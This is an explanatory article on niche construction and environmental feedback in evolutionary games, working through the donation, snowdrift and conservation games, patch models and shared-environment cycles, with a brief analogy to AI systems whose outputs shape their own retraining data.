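# Niche construction in evolutionary games and AI systems that shape their own training data or deployment environment

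## What are niche construction and social dilemmas?

Niche construction is when organisms change their environment and so change the natural selection acting on themselves or on others. The standard examples are beavers, which dam streams, and earthworms, which alter soil. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, even though all would do better if all cooperated. Such games are common in evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population when each player's payoff depends on what the others do. Some models combine the two subjects by having a player's strategy make its surroundings richer or poorer, which then affects who gains from cooperating.

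AI systems also alter their surroundings. A video recommender affects what people watch, and its developers may train the next version on those viewing records. This resembles niche construction, but organisms have offspring and rivals, and it isn't clear that a recommender has either.

### Beavers, earthworms and three tests

John Odling-Smee, a biologist at Oxford, coined the term "niche construction" in 1988. Richard Lewontin of Harvard had already objected to the idea that organisms passively adapt to existing conditions. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) defines a population's niche as the sum of the selection pressures on it, so constructing a niche means altering those pressures, not just moving earth or water.

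When a beaver dams a stream, it makes a lake, which changes how nutrients circulate, how dead matter decays and which plants grow along the banks. These changes alter selection on beaver traits unrelated to building, including social behaviour and vulnerability to disease. Much of the fit between earthworms and soil also comes from changes the worms make to the soil. Earthworms dry out easily, and according to the University of St Andrews they have kept the physiology of their freshwater ancestors despite millions of years on land. They survive because burrowing changes the structure of the soil and leaves behind a layer of mucus, which, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, makes the ground moist and rich in nutrients.

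Laland and colleagues give a simplified version of three tests that Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Under niche construction*, proposed for cases like these:

1. The organism significantly modifies its environment.
2. The modification changes the selection acting on some recipient, which may be the organism itself or another species.
3. At least one recipient population evolves in response.

A case counts as niche construction if it passes the tests of modification and changed selection. An evolutionary response shows that the construction has also affected evolution. The word "significantly" leaves room for judgement. Everything an organism does changes its environment a little, so researchers have to decide whether a change is large and lasting enough to plausibly affect selection. The evidence also varies between cases. For many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that the building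 altered the evolution of the builder or any other organism. Laland and colleagues count yeast among the better-studied cases. It modifies the fruit it lives on in a way that attracts fruit flies, which helps the yeast spread.

The behaviour that constructs a niche need not be genetic. Learned behaviour can also change selection if it recurs reliably enough. Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, give the example of dairy farming, which has no genes of its own and which people learn from one another. Milk products make most adult humans ill because their bodies produce too little of the enzyme that breaks down lactose. Gene variants that let adults digest milk are common in populations with a long history of dairy farming, and a statistical comparison of societies indicated that the farming spread before the variants did. In one mathematical model,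 the variant became common within the roughly 300 generations available only if the children of milk drinkers very reliably became milk drinkers.

### What later generations receive

Families of beavers often maintain a dam for decades, so young beavers grow up beside a lake they did not make. Biologists use the term "ecological inheritance" for an altered environment passed on to later occupants or generations. Offspring therefore inherit changed selection pressures as well as genes. Parents pass on genes by accurate copying, but the lake remains in place, and whichever animals live there next inherit it, whether or not they descend from the builders.

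Ecological inheritance also makes evolution lag behind changes in selection. Laland and Sterelny describe models with two genes, one affecting how much individuals add to a resource and the other affecting a trait whose value depends on the amount of that resource. For earthworms, the resource might be topsoil and the trait the structure of the skin. If selection stops favouring soil-processing, topsoil still accumulates for a number of generations and the skin gene keeps changing in its old direction, which the modellers call momentum. There is also inertia, meaning that once such a population has reached a stable equilibrium, moving it away takes longer or requires unusually strong selection.

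Niche construction is positive when on average it raises the fitness (success at surviving and reproducing) of the organisms that do it, and negative when it lowers that fitness. Some modellers instead use the terms for the effect on a resource. In *Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients*, a simulation of individuals on a grid, positive construction produces the resource and negative construction consumes it. The same behaviour can be positive in the first sense and negative in the second, since an animal may raise its fitness, at least for a while, by eating all the food around it.

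Researchers disagree about how often niche construction benefits the organism doing it. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) was written by one advocate and four sceptics, who agree that niche construction occurs but disagree over whether it is an evolutionary process in its own right. The advocate expects it to be beneficial in the short run, because selection or learning would weed out habits that were harmful on average, but grants that its effects can accumulate until a useful act becomes a damaging one. The sceptics see no such general tendency, and point to parasites that compete to extract as much as they can from a shared host and so kill it sooner. Niche construction here involves a social dilemma, because each parasite gains by taking more before its rivals do, but all of them lose the host as a result.

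### The donation game

The simplest social dilemma that biologists use is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Hauert, Saade and McAvoy (2018), in *Asymmetric evolutionary games with environmental feedback*, use b = 4 and c = 1 in their worked example. The player who chooses the row then receives:

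| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c = 3 | −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | b = 4 | 0 |

If a player's partner cooperates, the player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1, the cost of cooperating, whatever the partner does, so game theorists say that defection dominates. Yet two defectors get nothing, while two cooperators get 3 each. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) gives the example of two flatmates who both want the rubbish gone but each hope the other will take it out.

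The snowdrift game is a milder dilemma. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift that blocks the road. Both get home if either shovels, and if both shovel, they split the work. With the same numbers, defection no longer dominates, because a driver whose companion stays in the car gets a payoff of 3 by shoveling alone and 0 by staying in the car too.

### Why cooperators decline

A payoff table is enough to work out what a calculating player should do. Evolution involves no calculating, so the theory needs a rule that connects payoffs to numbers. The usual one is the replicator equation, by which, as *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) puts it in words, each strategy grows at a rate proportional to its payoff relative to the population average. Write x for the share of cooperators, f_C and f_D for the average payoffs of cooperators and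 defectors, and f_avg for the average over everyone. Then

dx/dt = x(f_C − f_avg).

Since f_avg = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D, the gap f_C − f_avg equals (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

Now put in the donation game. In a large, well-mixed population, where anyone is equally likely to meet anyone, a player's partner is a cooperator with probability x. A cooperator therefore earns f_C = x(b − c) + (1 − x)(−c) = bx − c on average, and a defector earns f_D = bx. The difference is −c, which gives

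dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so the share of cooperators always falls. The benefit b cancels out because defectors receive donations as often as cooperators do, so making cooperation more valuable to the recipient does not slow the decline.

With c = 1 and a population that starts half cooperators and half defectors, the share of cooperators falls to about 27 per cent after one unit of time, 5 per cent after three and under 1 per cent after five. The average payoff, (b − c)x, falls from 1.5 towards 0, even though selection favours the strategy with the higher payoff at every moment. A population made up entirely of cooperators would stay that way until a single defector appeared, whose payoff of 4 would exceed the cooperators' 3.

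Under the same equation, the population in the snowdrift game instead settles at a mix of cooperators and defectors. The share of cooperators is (b − c)/(b − c/2), or about 86 per cent with these numbers.

The replicator equation depends only on differences in payoff, so an environment that added 2 to every player's payoff would not change the decline of cooperators. To sustain cooperation, a changed environment has to favour cooperators over defectors or alter the costs and benefits of the game itself. Patch models, in which each player occupies the piece of ground that its strategy alters, are one way to produce such an effect.

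The decline also depends on partners meeting once and at random. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its move on what the other did before, which biologists call direct reciprocity. In Nowak (2026), *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated evolution reached nearly full cooperation in repeated donation games, even when the cost was more than 99 per cent of the benefit. This result held for large populations with fairly strong selection and intermediate to high mutation rates. In the example above, cooperation collapses even though the cost is only 25 per cent of the benefit, because players never knowingly meet the same partner again.

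### Imitation in place of birth

Hauert and colleagues allow players to take up a strategy "through imitation or inheritance", and the choice makes little difference to the mathematics. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a short proof for a simple imitation rule. A learner chosen at random from a large population compares its latest payoff with that of another randomly chosen player. If the other player's payoff was higher, the learner copies that player's strategy with a probability equal to the gap between their payoffs divided by the largest possible gap. Otherwise the learner keeps its own strategy. As the population grows towards infinity, the share of each strategy comes to follow the replicator equation, apart from a change in the unit of time.

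In the donation game above, the largest payoff gap is 5, between an exploited cooperator on −1 and a successful defector on 4. If that cooperator compares payoffs with that defector, it always switches. A cooperator on 3 who looks at a defector on 4 switches with probability 1/5. Defectors can also copy cooperators. For example, a defector who earned 0 against another defector copies a cooperator on 3 with probability 3/5. Over all possible encounters, switches to defection outnumber switches to cooperation, and the net change per unit of time is −x(1 − x)/5, which is one-fifth of the earlier rate.

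The proof requires the chance of copying to rise in strict proportion to the payoff gap. The replicator equation no longer follows under the Fermi rule, a popular alternative in which players sometimes mistakenly copy someone worse off. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) applies the equation to political behaviour that spreads by learning and imitation, with proportional imitation as an explicit assumption. Imitation removes the need for birth and death, but it still requires many players who can see how others fared and copy them.

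### The same question for a machine

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them.

- The **training distribution** is the mix of data from which a model learns, including how often each kind of example turns up.
- **Deployment** is the release of a trained model into use, where its outputs reach people or other systems.
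- **Retraining** is a further round of training, usually on newer data, which may include data that the deployed model has influenced.
- A **policy** is a learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation.
- **Reward** is the number that a learner receives after acting, and training adjusts the policy to increase it.

A payoff in the replicator equation changes how many players carry a strategy, whereas a reward can change the behaviour of a single learner that has no competitors. Policy and reward are therefore not exact counterparts of strategy and payoff in the biology.

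A related difficulty arises in evolutionary computation, where a program breeds and selects candidate solutions to a problem that normally stays fixed. *Epigenetic opportunities for evolutionary computation* observes that an algorithm able to reshape the problem to suit its own solutions may produce answers that are useless for the original task. A deployed model whose outputs enter its next training set can similarly change its task without anyone intending it.

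The lack of offspring may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated two types of unit that never reproduce. The environment produces the units, and each unit leaves a mark that makes its surroundings more likely to produce others of its type. At regular intervals the simulation removes every unit and leaves only the marks. The type that was better at altering its surroundings could still spread. The simulation was a proof of concept without mutation, and it still had a population of many units in which one type could gain on the other. A single AI system may have no such population. It can change what it learns from, but it is unclear what in it corresponds to offspring, rivals or surroundings of its own.

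## What happens when each player alters its own patch?

Hauert and colleagues model a population in which every player lives alone on a patch that is either rich or poor. Only rich patches give their occupants an extra benefit, e. The population therefore contains four types of player, since cooperators and defectors can each live on rich or poor patches. As before, x is the share of players who cooperate, and α is the share of patches that are rich.

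Each player has offspring at a rate equal to its fitness, which is its payoff plus a background fitness σ. The background fitness keeps birth rates from going negative when a cooperator loses more than it gains. Every patch is always occupied, so each offspring takes over a random patch and the previous occupant dies. The newcomer keeps its parent's strategy, but its environment is the patch it lands on. In *Class ATBT*, the notes to a program that simulates the model, Hauert contrasts these patch differences with genetic ones, such as being strong or weak, which offspring inherit along with the strategy.

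Ecological inheritance in this model means that an altered patch goes to whoever occupies it next, as with the beavers' lake. A cooperator that improves its patch benefits only while it stays there, and its offspring start again somewhere else. How long it benefits depends on turnover, the rate at which other players' offspring take over a patch. Because each birth displaces one occupant, turnover equals the average fitness of the population. If average fitness is 2, a typical patch changes occupants twice per unit of time.

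### Patches that never change

Suppose first that players have no effect on their patches. They play the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, half the patches are rich, and a rich patch adds e = 2 to its holder's payoff. At the start, half the players cooperate, and they hold all the rich patches. A cooperator's average payoff is then 3 and a defector's is 2, so cooperators begin to spread. With σ = 1, their share rises from 50 to about 52 per cent.

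After that it falls, and eventually the cooperators disappear. Their offspring land on poor patches as often as on rich ones, while defectors' offspring take over some of the rich patches that cooperators held. Hauert and colleagues track this with linkage, the covariance between being a cooperator and occupying a rich patch:

ν = x_r − xα,

where x_r is the share of the population made up of cooperators on rich patches. If strategies and patches were matched at random, x_r would equal xα and linkage would be zero. In the example, ν starts at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Turnover starts at 3.5, and linkage decays at that rate, halving about every fifth of a unit of time. The cooperators' good start delays their decline by only about half a unit.

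Once linkage disappears, rich patches are as common among defectors as among cooperators. They add αe (1 in this example) to each group's average payoff, so the long-run outcome is the same as in a donation game without patches.

Fixed patches can affect the outcome if they change the cost of cooperating. Hauert and colleagues imagine the snowdrift game on a steep road, where the driver on the uphill side can clear the snow at a cost of 1 and the driver on the valley side at a cost of 6. Getting home is worth 4 to each. If 60 per cent of the players are on the uphill side, the average cost is 3, and the population settles at 40 per cent cooperators. If only 10 per cent are, the average cost rises to 5.5, which is more than getting home is worth, and cooperation dies out. The long-run result depends only on the averaged game, so it doesn't matter whether the cooperators started on the uphill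 side.

### Letting players change the ground

Hauert and colleagues then introduce a "conservation game", in which players no longer interact with each other, only with their patches. A cooperator gives up c of its payoff to tend its patch, which keeps a rich patch rich and restores a poor one at rate λ. A defector gives up nothing. Under a defector, a rich patch turns poor at rate λρ and a poor one stays poor. So λ sets how fast patches change, and ρ is the speed of degradation relative to restoration. When ρ is above 1, defectors degrade patches faster than cooperators restore them.

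The share of cooperators now changes according to

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x) + eν.

The term −c x(1 − x) is the steady decline from the donation game. The term eν is the contribution from the patches, which is positive when cooperators hold more than their share of the rich patches and negative when defectors do.

It helps to write linkage in terms of two proportions. Let p_C be the proportion of cooperators who are on rich patches, and p_D the same proportion for defectors. Then ν = x(1 − x)(p_C − p_D), and the equation becomes

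dx/dt = x(1 − x)[e(p_C − p_D) − c].

Cooperators spread if the benefit of spending more time than defectors on rich patches exceeds the payoff they give up to tend them. This condition does not depend on the total number of rich patches, so a landscape with 90 per cent rich patches gives cooperators no advantage if defectors hold those patches just as often. In a model where everyone shares one environment, cooperators and defectors experience rich conditions equally often by definition (p_C = p_D), so the environment has to help cooperators in some other way.

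Biologists often use assortment to explain helping that disadvantages the helper. Assortment means that helpers meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. Hauert and colleagues describe linkage as a form of assortment too. In their model, cooperators meet defectors as often as anyone else does, but make up for the losses by being on better patches.

Linkage itself has to come from somewhere. When restoration and degradation are equally fast (ρ = 1), it changes according to

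dν/dt = λx(1 − x) − (λ + T)ν,

where T is turnover. The term λx(1 − x) is the rate at which players sort the patches, as cooperators make their poor patches rich and defectors make their rich patches poor. The term −λν is there because sorting slows down as fewer mismatched patches remain. The term −Tν is the effect of newcomers landing at random. If λ is zero, only −Tν is left, and linkage decays to nothing, as it did on the patches that never change.

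Setting dν/dt to zero gives the level at which sorting and turnover balance, and it has a simple form:

p_C − p_D = λ/(λ + T).

So the cooperators' advantage depends on how fast patches change compared with how fast they pass to new players. If the two rates are equal, the proportion on rich patches is 50 percentage points higher among cooperators than among defectors. If patches pass to new players nine times as fast as they change, the gap is 10 points.

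### The conservation game in numbers

Hauert and colleagues run the conservation game with e = 3, c = 1, σ = 1 and ρ = 1, and vary only λ, the speed of patch change. At λ = 0.4, the patches deteriorate and defectors take over. At λ = 2, cooperators restore patches quickly enough to take over. At λ = 1, the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors, whether it starts with 10 or 80 per cent cooperators.

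In the last case, half of the patches are rich, and the four types make up these shares of the population:

| | Rich patch | Poor patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Defectors** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Two thirds of the cooperators hold rich patches, but only one third of the defectors do. With a benefit of 3, cooperators receive 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average and defectors receive 3 × 1/3 = 1. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1, so both types earn an average of 1 and neither gains on the other.

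Individual patches keep changing. Average fitness is 2, so each patch gets a new occupant twice per unit of time, and newcomers keep landing on patches that do not match their strategy. Occupants correct some of these mismatches before another newcomer arrives. The share of cooperators stays level because new mismatches appear as fast as occupants remove them.

### When rare cooperators can spread

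The same reasoning shows when cooperators can get started at all. Take a population of defectors on poor patches, and add one cooperator, which lands on a poor patch like everyone else's. From then on, one of two things can happen to it. It may restore the patch, which happens at rate λ, or someone else's offspring may take the patch over first. A defector on a poor patch has only its background fitness, so patches change hands at rate σ. The chance that restoration comes first is

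λ/(λ + σ).

This is also the share of its life that the cooperator can expect to spend on a rich patch. It expects to hold the patch for 1/σ units of time in all, and to wait 1/(λ + σ) of them until it has either restored the patch or lost it. Its average gain is therefore eλ/(λ + σ), while it pays c the whole time. Cooperators can invade if

eλ/(λ + σ) > c.

Hauert and colleagues give the condition in an equivalent form, λ > cσ/(e − c). With e = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1, the threshold is λ = 0.5. The rearranged version shows more clearly that the cooperator's cost is immediate and certain, while the benefit arrives only if it keeps its patch long enough. The fraction λ/(λ + σ) reduces that benefit much as a discount factor, the weight a learner gives to reward one step later, reduces future reward.

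The benefit must exceed the cost, because the fraction is always below 1. If restoring a patch takes as long on average as losing it, the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

Now reverse the situation, and put one defector among cooperators on rich patches. It saves c, and it loses e once its neglected patch turns poor. Turnover is higher than before, because each resident has a fitness of σ + e − c, or 3 with these numbers. The defector therefore has less time to suffer from its own neglect. Cooperators keep it out if

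eλρ/(λρ + σ + e − c) > c,

which works out as λρ > 1.5. With ρ = 1, the three cases compare as follows.

| λ | Rare cooperator's average gain from its patch (cost saved by defecting: 1) | Rare defector's average loss from its patch (cost saved by defecting: 1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0.86 | 0.35 | All defect |
| **1** | 1.50 | 0.75 | Half cooperate |
| **2** | 2.00 | 1.20 | All cooperate |

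Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, cooperators and defectors can each invade the other, so both persist. The share of cooperators is λ − 0.5, which rises from 0 to 1 over this range. The two coexist because a more cooperative population is more prosperous and reproduces faster, which shortens the time that players hold their patches and weakens the reward for looking after them.

Background fitness also affects the long-run outcome when players change their patches, though it has no effect on fixed patches. At λ = 1, raising background fitness σ from 1 to 3 cuts the rare cooperator's average gain from 1.5 to 0.75, and cooperation fails. Every player's fitness rises by the same amount, but every player also loses its patch sooner.

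This effect depends on each birth displacing an occupant and on offspring being able to land on any patch. If newcomers could settle only on vacant patches, a higher birth rate would not necessarily shorten anyone's stay. If offspring tended to take over their parent's patch, a family of cooperators could keep the patch it had improved, and slow restoration would be less of a disadvantage.

### How much damage defectors do

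Cooperation fares better in the conservation game when defectors ruin their patches faster, because a defector ruins only its own patch and so bears much of the loss itself.

At λ = 0.4, where defectors win if ρ = 1, Hauert and colleagues raise ρ to 5. Rare cooperators still cannot spread, because ρ does not affect how quickly they restore poor patches. But λρ is now 2, above the threshold of 1.5, so a population of cooperators can keep defectors out. The outcome therefore depends on the starting share of cooperators. In one pair of runs, they take over from 57 per cent and die out from 54 per cent.

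Slow degradation, by contrast, favours defectors. At λ = 2, cooperators take over when ρ = 1. When ρ = 0.1, a defector that lands on a rich patch can usually live off it for the rest of its life. Cooperators then make up only about 10 per cent of the population, though 39 per cent of the patches are rich. Defectors occupy most of those rich patches, living on what earlier cooperators left behind. The population sometimes approaches this mixture through damped oscillations.

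The paper's preprint at one point describes ρ above 1 as faster restoration, but its dynamical equations make degradation faster when ρ is above 1. Its general formula for linkage at equilibrium also has a stray minus sign. Under the dynamical equations, linkage is positive whenever the two types coexist in the conservation game.

All these results assume that only the occupant benefits from a rich patch. *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (Lee, Flack and Krakauer, 2022) shows why a similar assumption matters. Its model organisms must track an environment that switches between two states, and some of them put effort into making it switch less often. A steadier environment is easier for everybody to track, but only those who steadied it spend the effort, so free riders can invade. Lee and colleagues conclude that stabilising the environment is a competitive strategy only if those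 who do it can monopolise the resources it brings. They suggest that animals might do this by hiding food or by leaving scent trails that others cannot detect. Cooperators in the patch model have such a monopoly from the start, but they lose it when another player takes over the patch.

### Adding gifts to other players

So far cooperators have either helped a partner or restored their patch. Hauert and colleagues next let a cooperator do both for a single cost c, giving its partners a benefit b and restoring its own patch. The equation for dx/dt stays the same because b cancels, as it did in the plain donation game.

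Take b = 4, c = 1, e = 2 and σ = 1. A rare cooperator among defectors receives no gifts, so b does not affect its chances. It spreads if 2λ/(λ + 1) > 1, which requires λ > 1. But b does affect whether a population of cooperators can keep defectors out. Each cooperator on a rich patch has a fitness of 1 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 6, so patches change hands six times per unit of time. A rare defector then loses 2λρ/(λρ + 6) on average, which exceeds the cost of 1 only if λρ > 6. Without gifts, λρ would only have to exceed 2.

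More generous cooperators therefore find it harder to keep defectors out. Their gifts raise the birth rate of everyone they meet, so offspring take over patches more often and linkage decays faster. In the equation for linkage, b appears only as part of turnover.

With ρ = 1, the share of cooperators between the two thresholds is

x = [λ(e − c)/c − σ]/(b − c + e).

At λ = 3.5 this gives 50 per cent, and doubling b to 8 lowers it to 28 per cent. Average fitness is 3.5 in both cases, because a mixture can hold steady only at the turnover where the advantage from linkage just covers the cost, and that turnover does not depend on b. The fall in the number of givers exactly cancels the gain from larger gifts. Once cooperators have taken over completely, a larger b does raise everyone's payoff.

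For other values of ρ, the outcomes are much the same as in the conservation game. Players defect when patches change and degrade slowly, and speeding up either process can restore cooperation. Hauert and colleagues also find a small range of values in which the population ends up either fully cooperative or mixed, depending on how it starts.

The snowdrift game has a different outcome when patch quality affects the effort of clearing the road. Suppose getting home raises a player's payoff by 4, clearing the road lowers it by 1 on a rich patch and 6 on a poor one, and σ = 2. A rare cooperator whose partners all defect then loses 2 on a poor patch and gains 3 on a rich one. Its gains outweigh its losses only if it restores its patch fast enough, at a rate λ > 4/3. Above that rate, cooperators and defectors coexist for any ρ.

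Below that threshold, rapid degradation harms cooperators instead of helping them. Defectors leave behind so many poor patches that cooperators keep ending up on them, where the work takes more effort. If degradation is slow, an existing mix of cooperators and defectors can persist, but a few cooperators cannot establish one in a population of defectors.

### Cooperators who use up their patch

In the cases so far, cooperators improve their patches. Hauert and colleagues also consider cooperators who take resources from their patches to provide benefits to others. These cooperators degrade their patches, as defectors did in the conservation game. A rich patch turns poor at rate λ under a cooperator, and a poor one cannot recover while a cooperator occupies it. Defectors extract nothing, so poor patches under them recover at rate λρ.

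The most surprising results come from a harmony game, in which cooperation is best for both the individual and the group. Suppose a cooperator gives its partner 4 and gains 1 for itself. Without patches, cooperators take over. Now suppose rich patches yield e = 2 and σ is zero.

A rare cooperator among defectors lands on a rich patch. It gains 1 throughout, but loses 2 once it has made the patch poor. Turnover is 2, so it spends λ/(λ + 2) of its life on a poor patch, and its losses exceed its gains if λ > 2. A rare defector among cooperators lands on a poor patch, where turnover is 5. It loses 1 throughout, but gains 2 once the patch recovers, so its gains exceed its losses if λρ > 5.

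At λ = 3 and ρ = 2, feedback from the patches creates a social dilemma in a game that did not have one. Both conditions favour defectors, and universal defection is the only stable outcome. Everyone ends up on a rich patch, earning 2. In a population of cooperators, each player would have earned 5 even on a poor patch, with 1 gained directly and 4 received in gifts.

Slower change protects cooperators in this case. They take over if λ is below 2 and λρ is below 5, because patches change hands before the cooperators who exploited them suffer the effects. Rapid turnover likewise let defectors in the conservation game escape the effects of their neglect. Turnover therefore favours whichever strategy harms its own patch, regardless of how that strategy treats other players.

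Cycles can appear when cooperating benefits the cooperator on rich patches but not on poor ones. In another version of the model, a cooperator always gives its partner 4, and itself gains 1 on a rich patch or loses 1 on a poor patch. Rich patches give no separate benefit, and σ = 1. A population of only cooperators is never stable, because they would all be on poor patches, where a defector does better. If λ is below 1, a population of only defectors isn't stable either, because a cooperator that lands on a rich patch gains more there than it later loses.

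If poor patches recover quickly, the two types settle into a steady mixture. If they recover slowly, the population can cycle indefinitely. Cooperators spread while rich patches are plentiful, but they deplete them until most cooperators are on poor patches, where cooperating is a disadvantage. Defectors then replace them, which lets the patches gradually recover. Once there are enough rich patches for cooperation to be an advantage again, the few remaining cooperators start to spread. When λ is above 1, cooperators deplete their patches too fast to sustain this cycle, and with few exceptions they die out.

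Hauert and colleagues compare these cycles to blooms of toxic algae. A rich patch corresponds to water with predators in it, and the cooperators are the algae that make a toxin. Making the toxin takes resources, but while predators are present it protects the cell or kills prey for it. Once the toxin has driven the predators away, all the algae benefit, including those that make none, and selection then favors the non-producers. The model can reproduce the general pattern of these blooms, but it is not fitted to measurements of real ones.

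These cycles come from equations for an infinitely large population in which anyone can meet anyone, and real populations may not sustain them. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) describes a related model in which each link between two players has its own environment. Cooperation makes a link rich, and a rich link favours defection, so cooperation undermines itself in a similar way. The equations for this model also predict lasting cycles. But in simulations of 1,000 players who could all meet, every run in one setting ended with a single strategy after at most one cycle, because the cycle brought the rarer strategy so close to extinction that chance removed it. In another setting, the swings were smaller and continued for as long as the simulation ran. On networks where each player had only four neighbours, the oscillations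 died away and the population settled at a mixture of strategies.

The players in the patch model have no neighbours, and adding them may also change the results in other ways. According to Betz and colleagues' review of earlier work, models that give each player or neighbourhood its own environment often, but not always, show more cooperation on networks.

Hauert and colleagues finally consider opportunists, who cooperate only when they are on a rich patch and doing so doesn't lower their own payoff. Their cooperation benefits both them and others but degrades their patches. On poor patches they are as passive as defectors, but their patches never recover. With any positive background fitness, the whole population ends up as opportunists on poor patches, and cooperation stops.

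## What changes when the altered environment is shared?

Everyone who uses a fishery, a pasture or the text of the web finds it in the same condition. Linkage therefore cannot favour cooperators, but the environment can still help them if it changes the game so that cooperating has the higher payoff when conditions are poor and defecting does when they are rich.

Much of the later work builds on a model by Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*. A tragedy of the commons is the ruin of a shared resource by users who each gain from taking more. In the model, a single number n describes the environment, from 0 (poor) to 1 (rich). The share of cooperators, x, follows the replicator equation as before, and the environment follows

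dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

Cooperators improve the environment at a rate θ and defectors degrade it at a rate of 1, so n rises when the total improvement exceeds the total damage. The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1, and ε sets how fast the environment changes compared with the players' strategies.

The main example uses these payoffs for the player who chooses the row:

| | Rich, partner cooperates | Rich, partner defects | Poor, partner cooperates | Poor, partner defects |
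|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The game in the rich environment is an ordinary social dilemma. In the poor environment the two rows swap places, and cooperating is better whatever the partner does. For values of n in between, players receive a weighted average of the two games. The cooperators' advantage is then

f_C − f_D = (1 + x)(1 − 2n),

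so cooperators spread whenever n is below one half and decline whenever it is above.

### Once round the cycle

If cooperators restore the environment twice as fast as defectors degrade it (θ = 2), the bracket in the equation for n becomes 3x − 1, so the environment stops changing when a third of the players cooperate.

If ε = 1 and a third of the players start out cooperating in a poor environment (n = 0.1), cooperating has the higher payoff, so cooperators spread. Once they exceed a third of the population, the environment starts to recover. By the time n reaches 0.5, they make up 82 per cent. Defecting then has the higher payoff and the cooperators' share falls, but the environment keeps improving until that share is back to a third, when n peaks at 0.9. The environment then deteriorates while cooperators continue to decline, reaching their lowest share, 5 per cent, when n is back at 0.5.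 Their share then grows while the environment continues to worsen, until n returns to 0.1 with a third of the players cooperating.

The loop then repeats exactly. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that never changes,

x(1 − x)/(1 + x)² × [n(1 − n)]^(1/ε),

and each starting point fixes its value and therefore its own closed loop. The only exception is the rest point at x = 1/3 and n = 1/2, where nothing moves.

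Over a full cycle, the share of cooperators averages exactly one third, the same as at the rest point, because gains and losses in n must cancel for n to return to its starting value. In general, the average is 1/(1 + θ), so cooperators are rarer when they are better at restoring the environment. Fewer of them are then enough to make it rich, and a rich environment favours defectors.

Swings in strategy are much larger when the environment changes slowly. With ε = 0.1, the value Weitz and colleagues use in their plots, the share of cooperators falls from the same starting point to below 5 in a million. In the equations, cooperators always recover, but in a population of 10,000 they would already have died out.

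The payoffs in this example are convenient rather than realistic, since two cooperators get 5 each in a ruined environment and only 3 in a rich one. In a second example from Weitz and colleagues, two cooperators get 3.5 each in a poor environment and 4 in a rich one. The loops then widen instead of closing, and the population spends longer and longer near each of four extremes: everyone cooperating in a rich environment, everyone defecting in a rich one, everyone defecting in a poor one and everyone cooperating in a poor one. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. With other payoffs, the loops shrink towards a steady mixture, and the population avoids the tragedy.

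### Leading a change and following one

Four quantities largely determine which of these happens. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, describe them as the incentives to lead and to follow each of two kinds of change. A gold rush is a switch to heavy use of a rich environment, and an environmental movement is a switch to restraint in a poor one. The incentive to lead is what a player gains by switching when nobody else has, and the incentive to follow is what the last player gains by switching when everyone else has.

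| Incentive | Closed loops | Widening loops | Depends on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead a gold rush** | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Follow a gold rush** | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Lead an environmental movement** | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Follow an environmental movement** | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The "Closed loops" and "Widening loops" columns show the two examples from Weitz and colleagues. In their model, when all four incentives are positive, the loops widen if the product of the two incentives to follow exceeds the product of the two incentives to lead. In the widening example, the products are 0.375 and 0.125. Strong incentives to follow make a change speed up as it spreads, so the population overshoots. In the closed example, both products are 2, and a small change to any payoff would make the loops widen or shrink.

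The speed of the environment, ε, does not appear in this condition. Tilman and colleagues trace its absence to an unusual assumption, that the environment changes only when players change it. Real fish stocks regrow and pollution decays. For a pollutant that decays at a rate of 1, they obtain

dn/dt = ε(x − n),

where n is high when there is little pollution. If 60 per cent of players keep their emissions low, n now settles at 0.6. In the model of Weitz and colleagues with θ = 2, the same 60 per cent would eventually drive n all the way to 1.

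Cycles then require a slow environment, and followers must still have the stronger incentives. The last column of the table is an example from Tilman and colleagues, with a rest point at x = n = 0.58. If the environment were held fixed there, a small surplus of cooperators would grow at a rate of about 0.065, because each new cooperator makes cooperating more attractive to the rest. After a disturbance, the environment returns to its own level at a rate ε. If ε is above 0.065, the environment responds soon enough to stop the surplus, and the mixture is stable. If ε is lower, the response comes too late, and the population overshoots in alternating directions until it settles into a cycle of constant size.

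In the original model, the environment has no level of its own to return to. When exactly a third of players cooperate, n stays at its current value, so a faster environment adds no damping. Tilman and colleagues show that this is a special case by imagining an environment made up of fish that hide or come out depending on how predators behave. If every fish responds at the same threshold, the result is the model of Weitz and colleagues, but any variation in the thresholds makes the environment's speed matter again.

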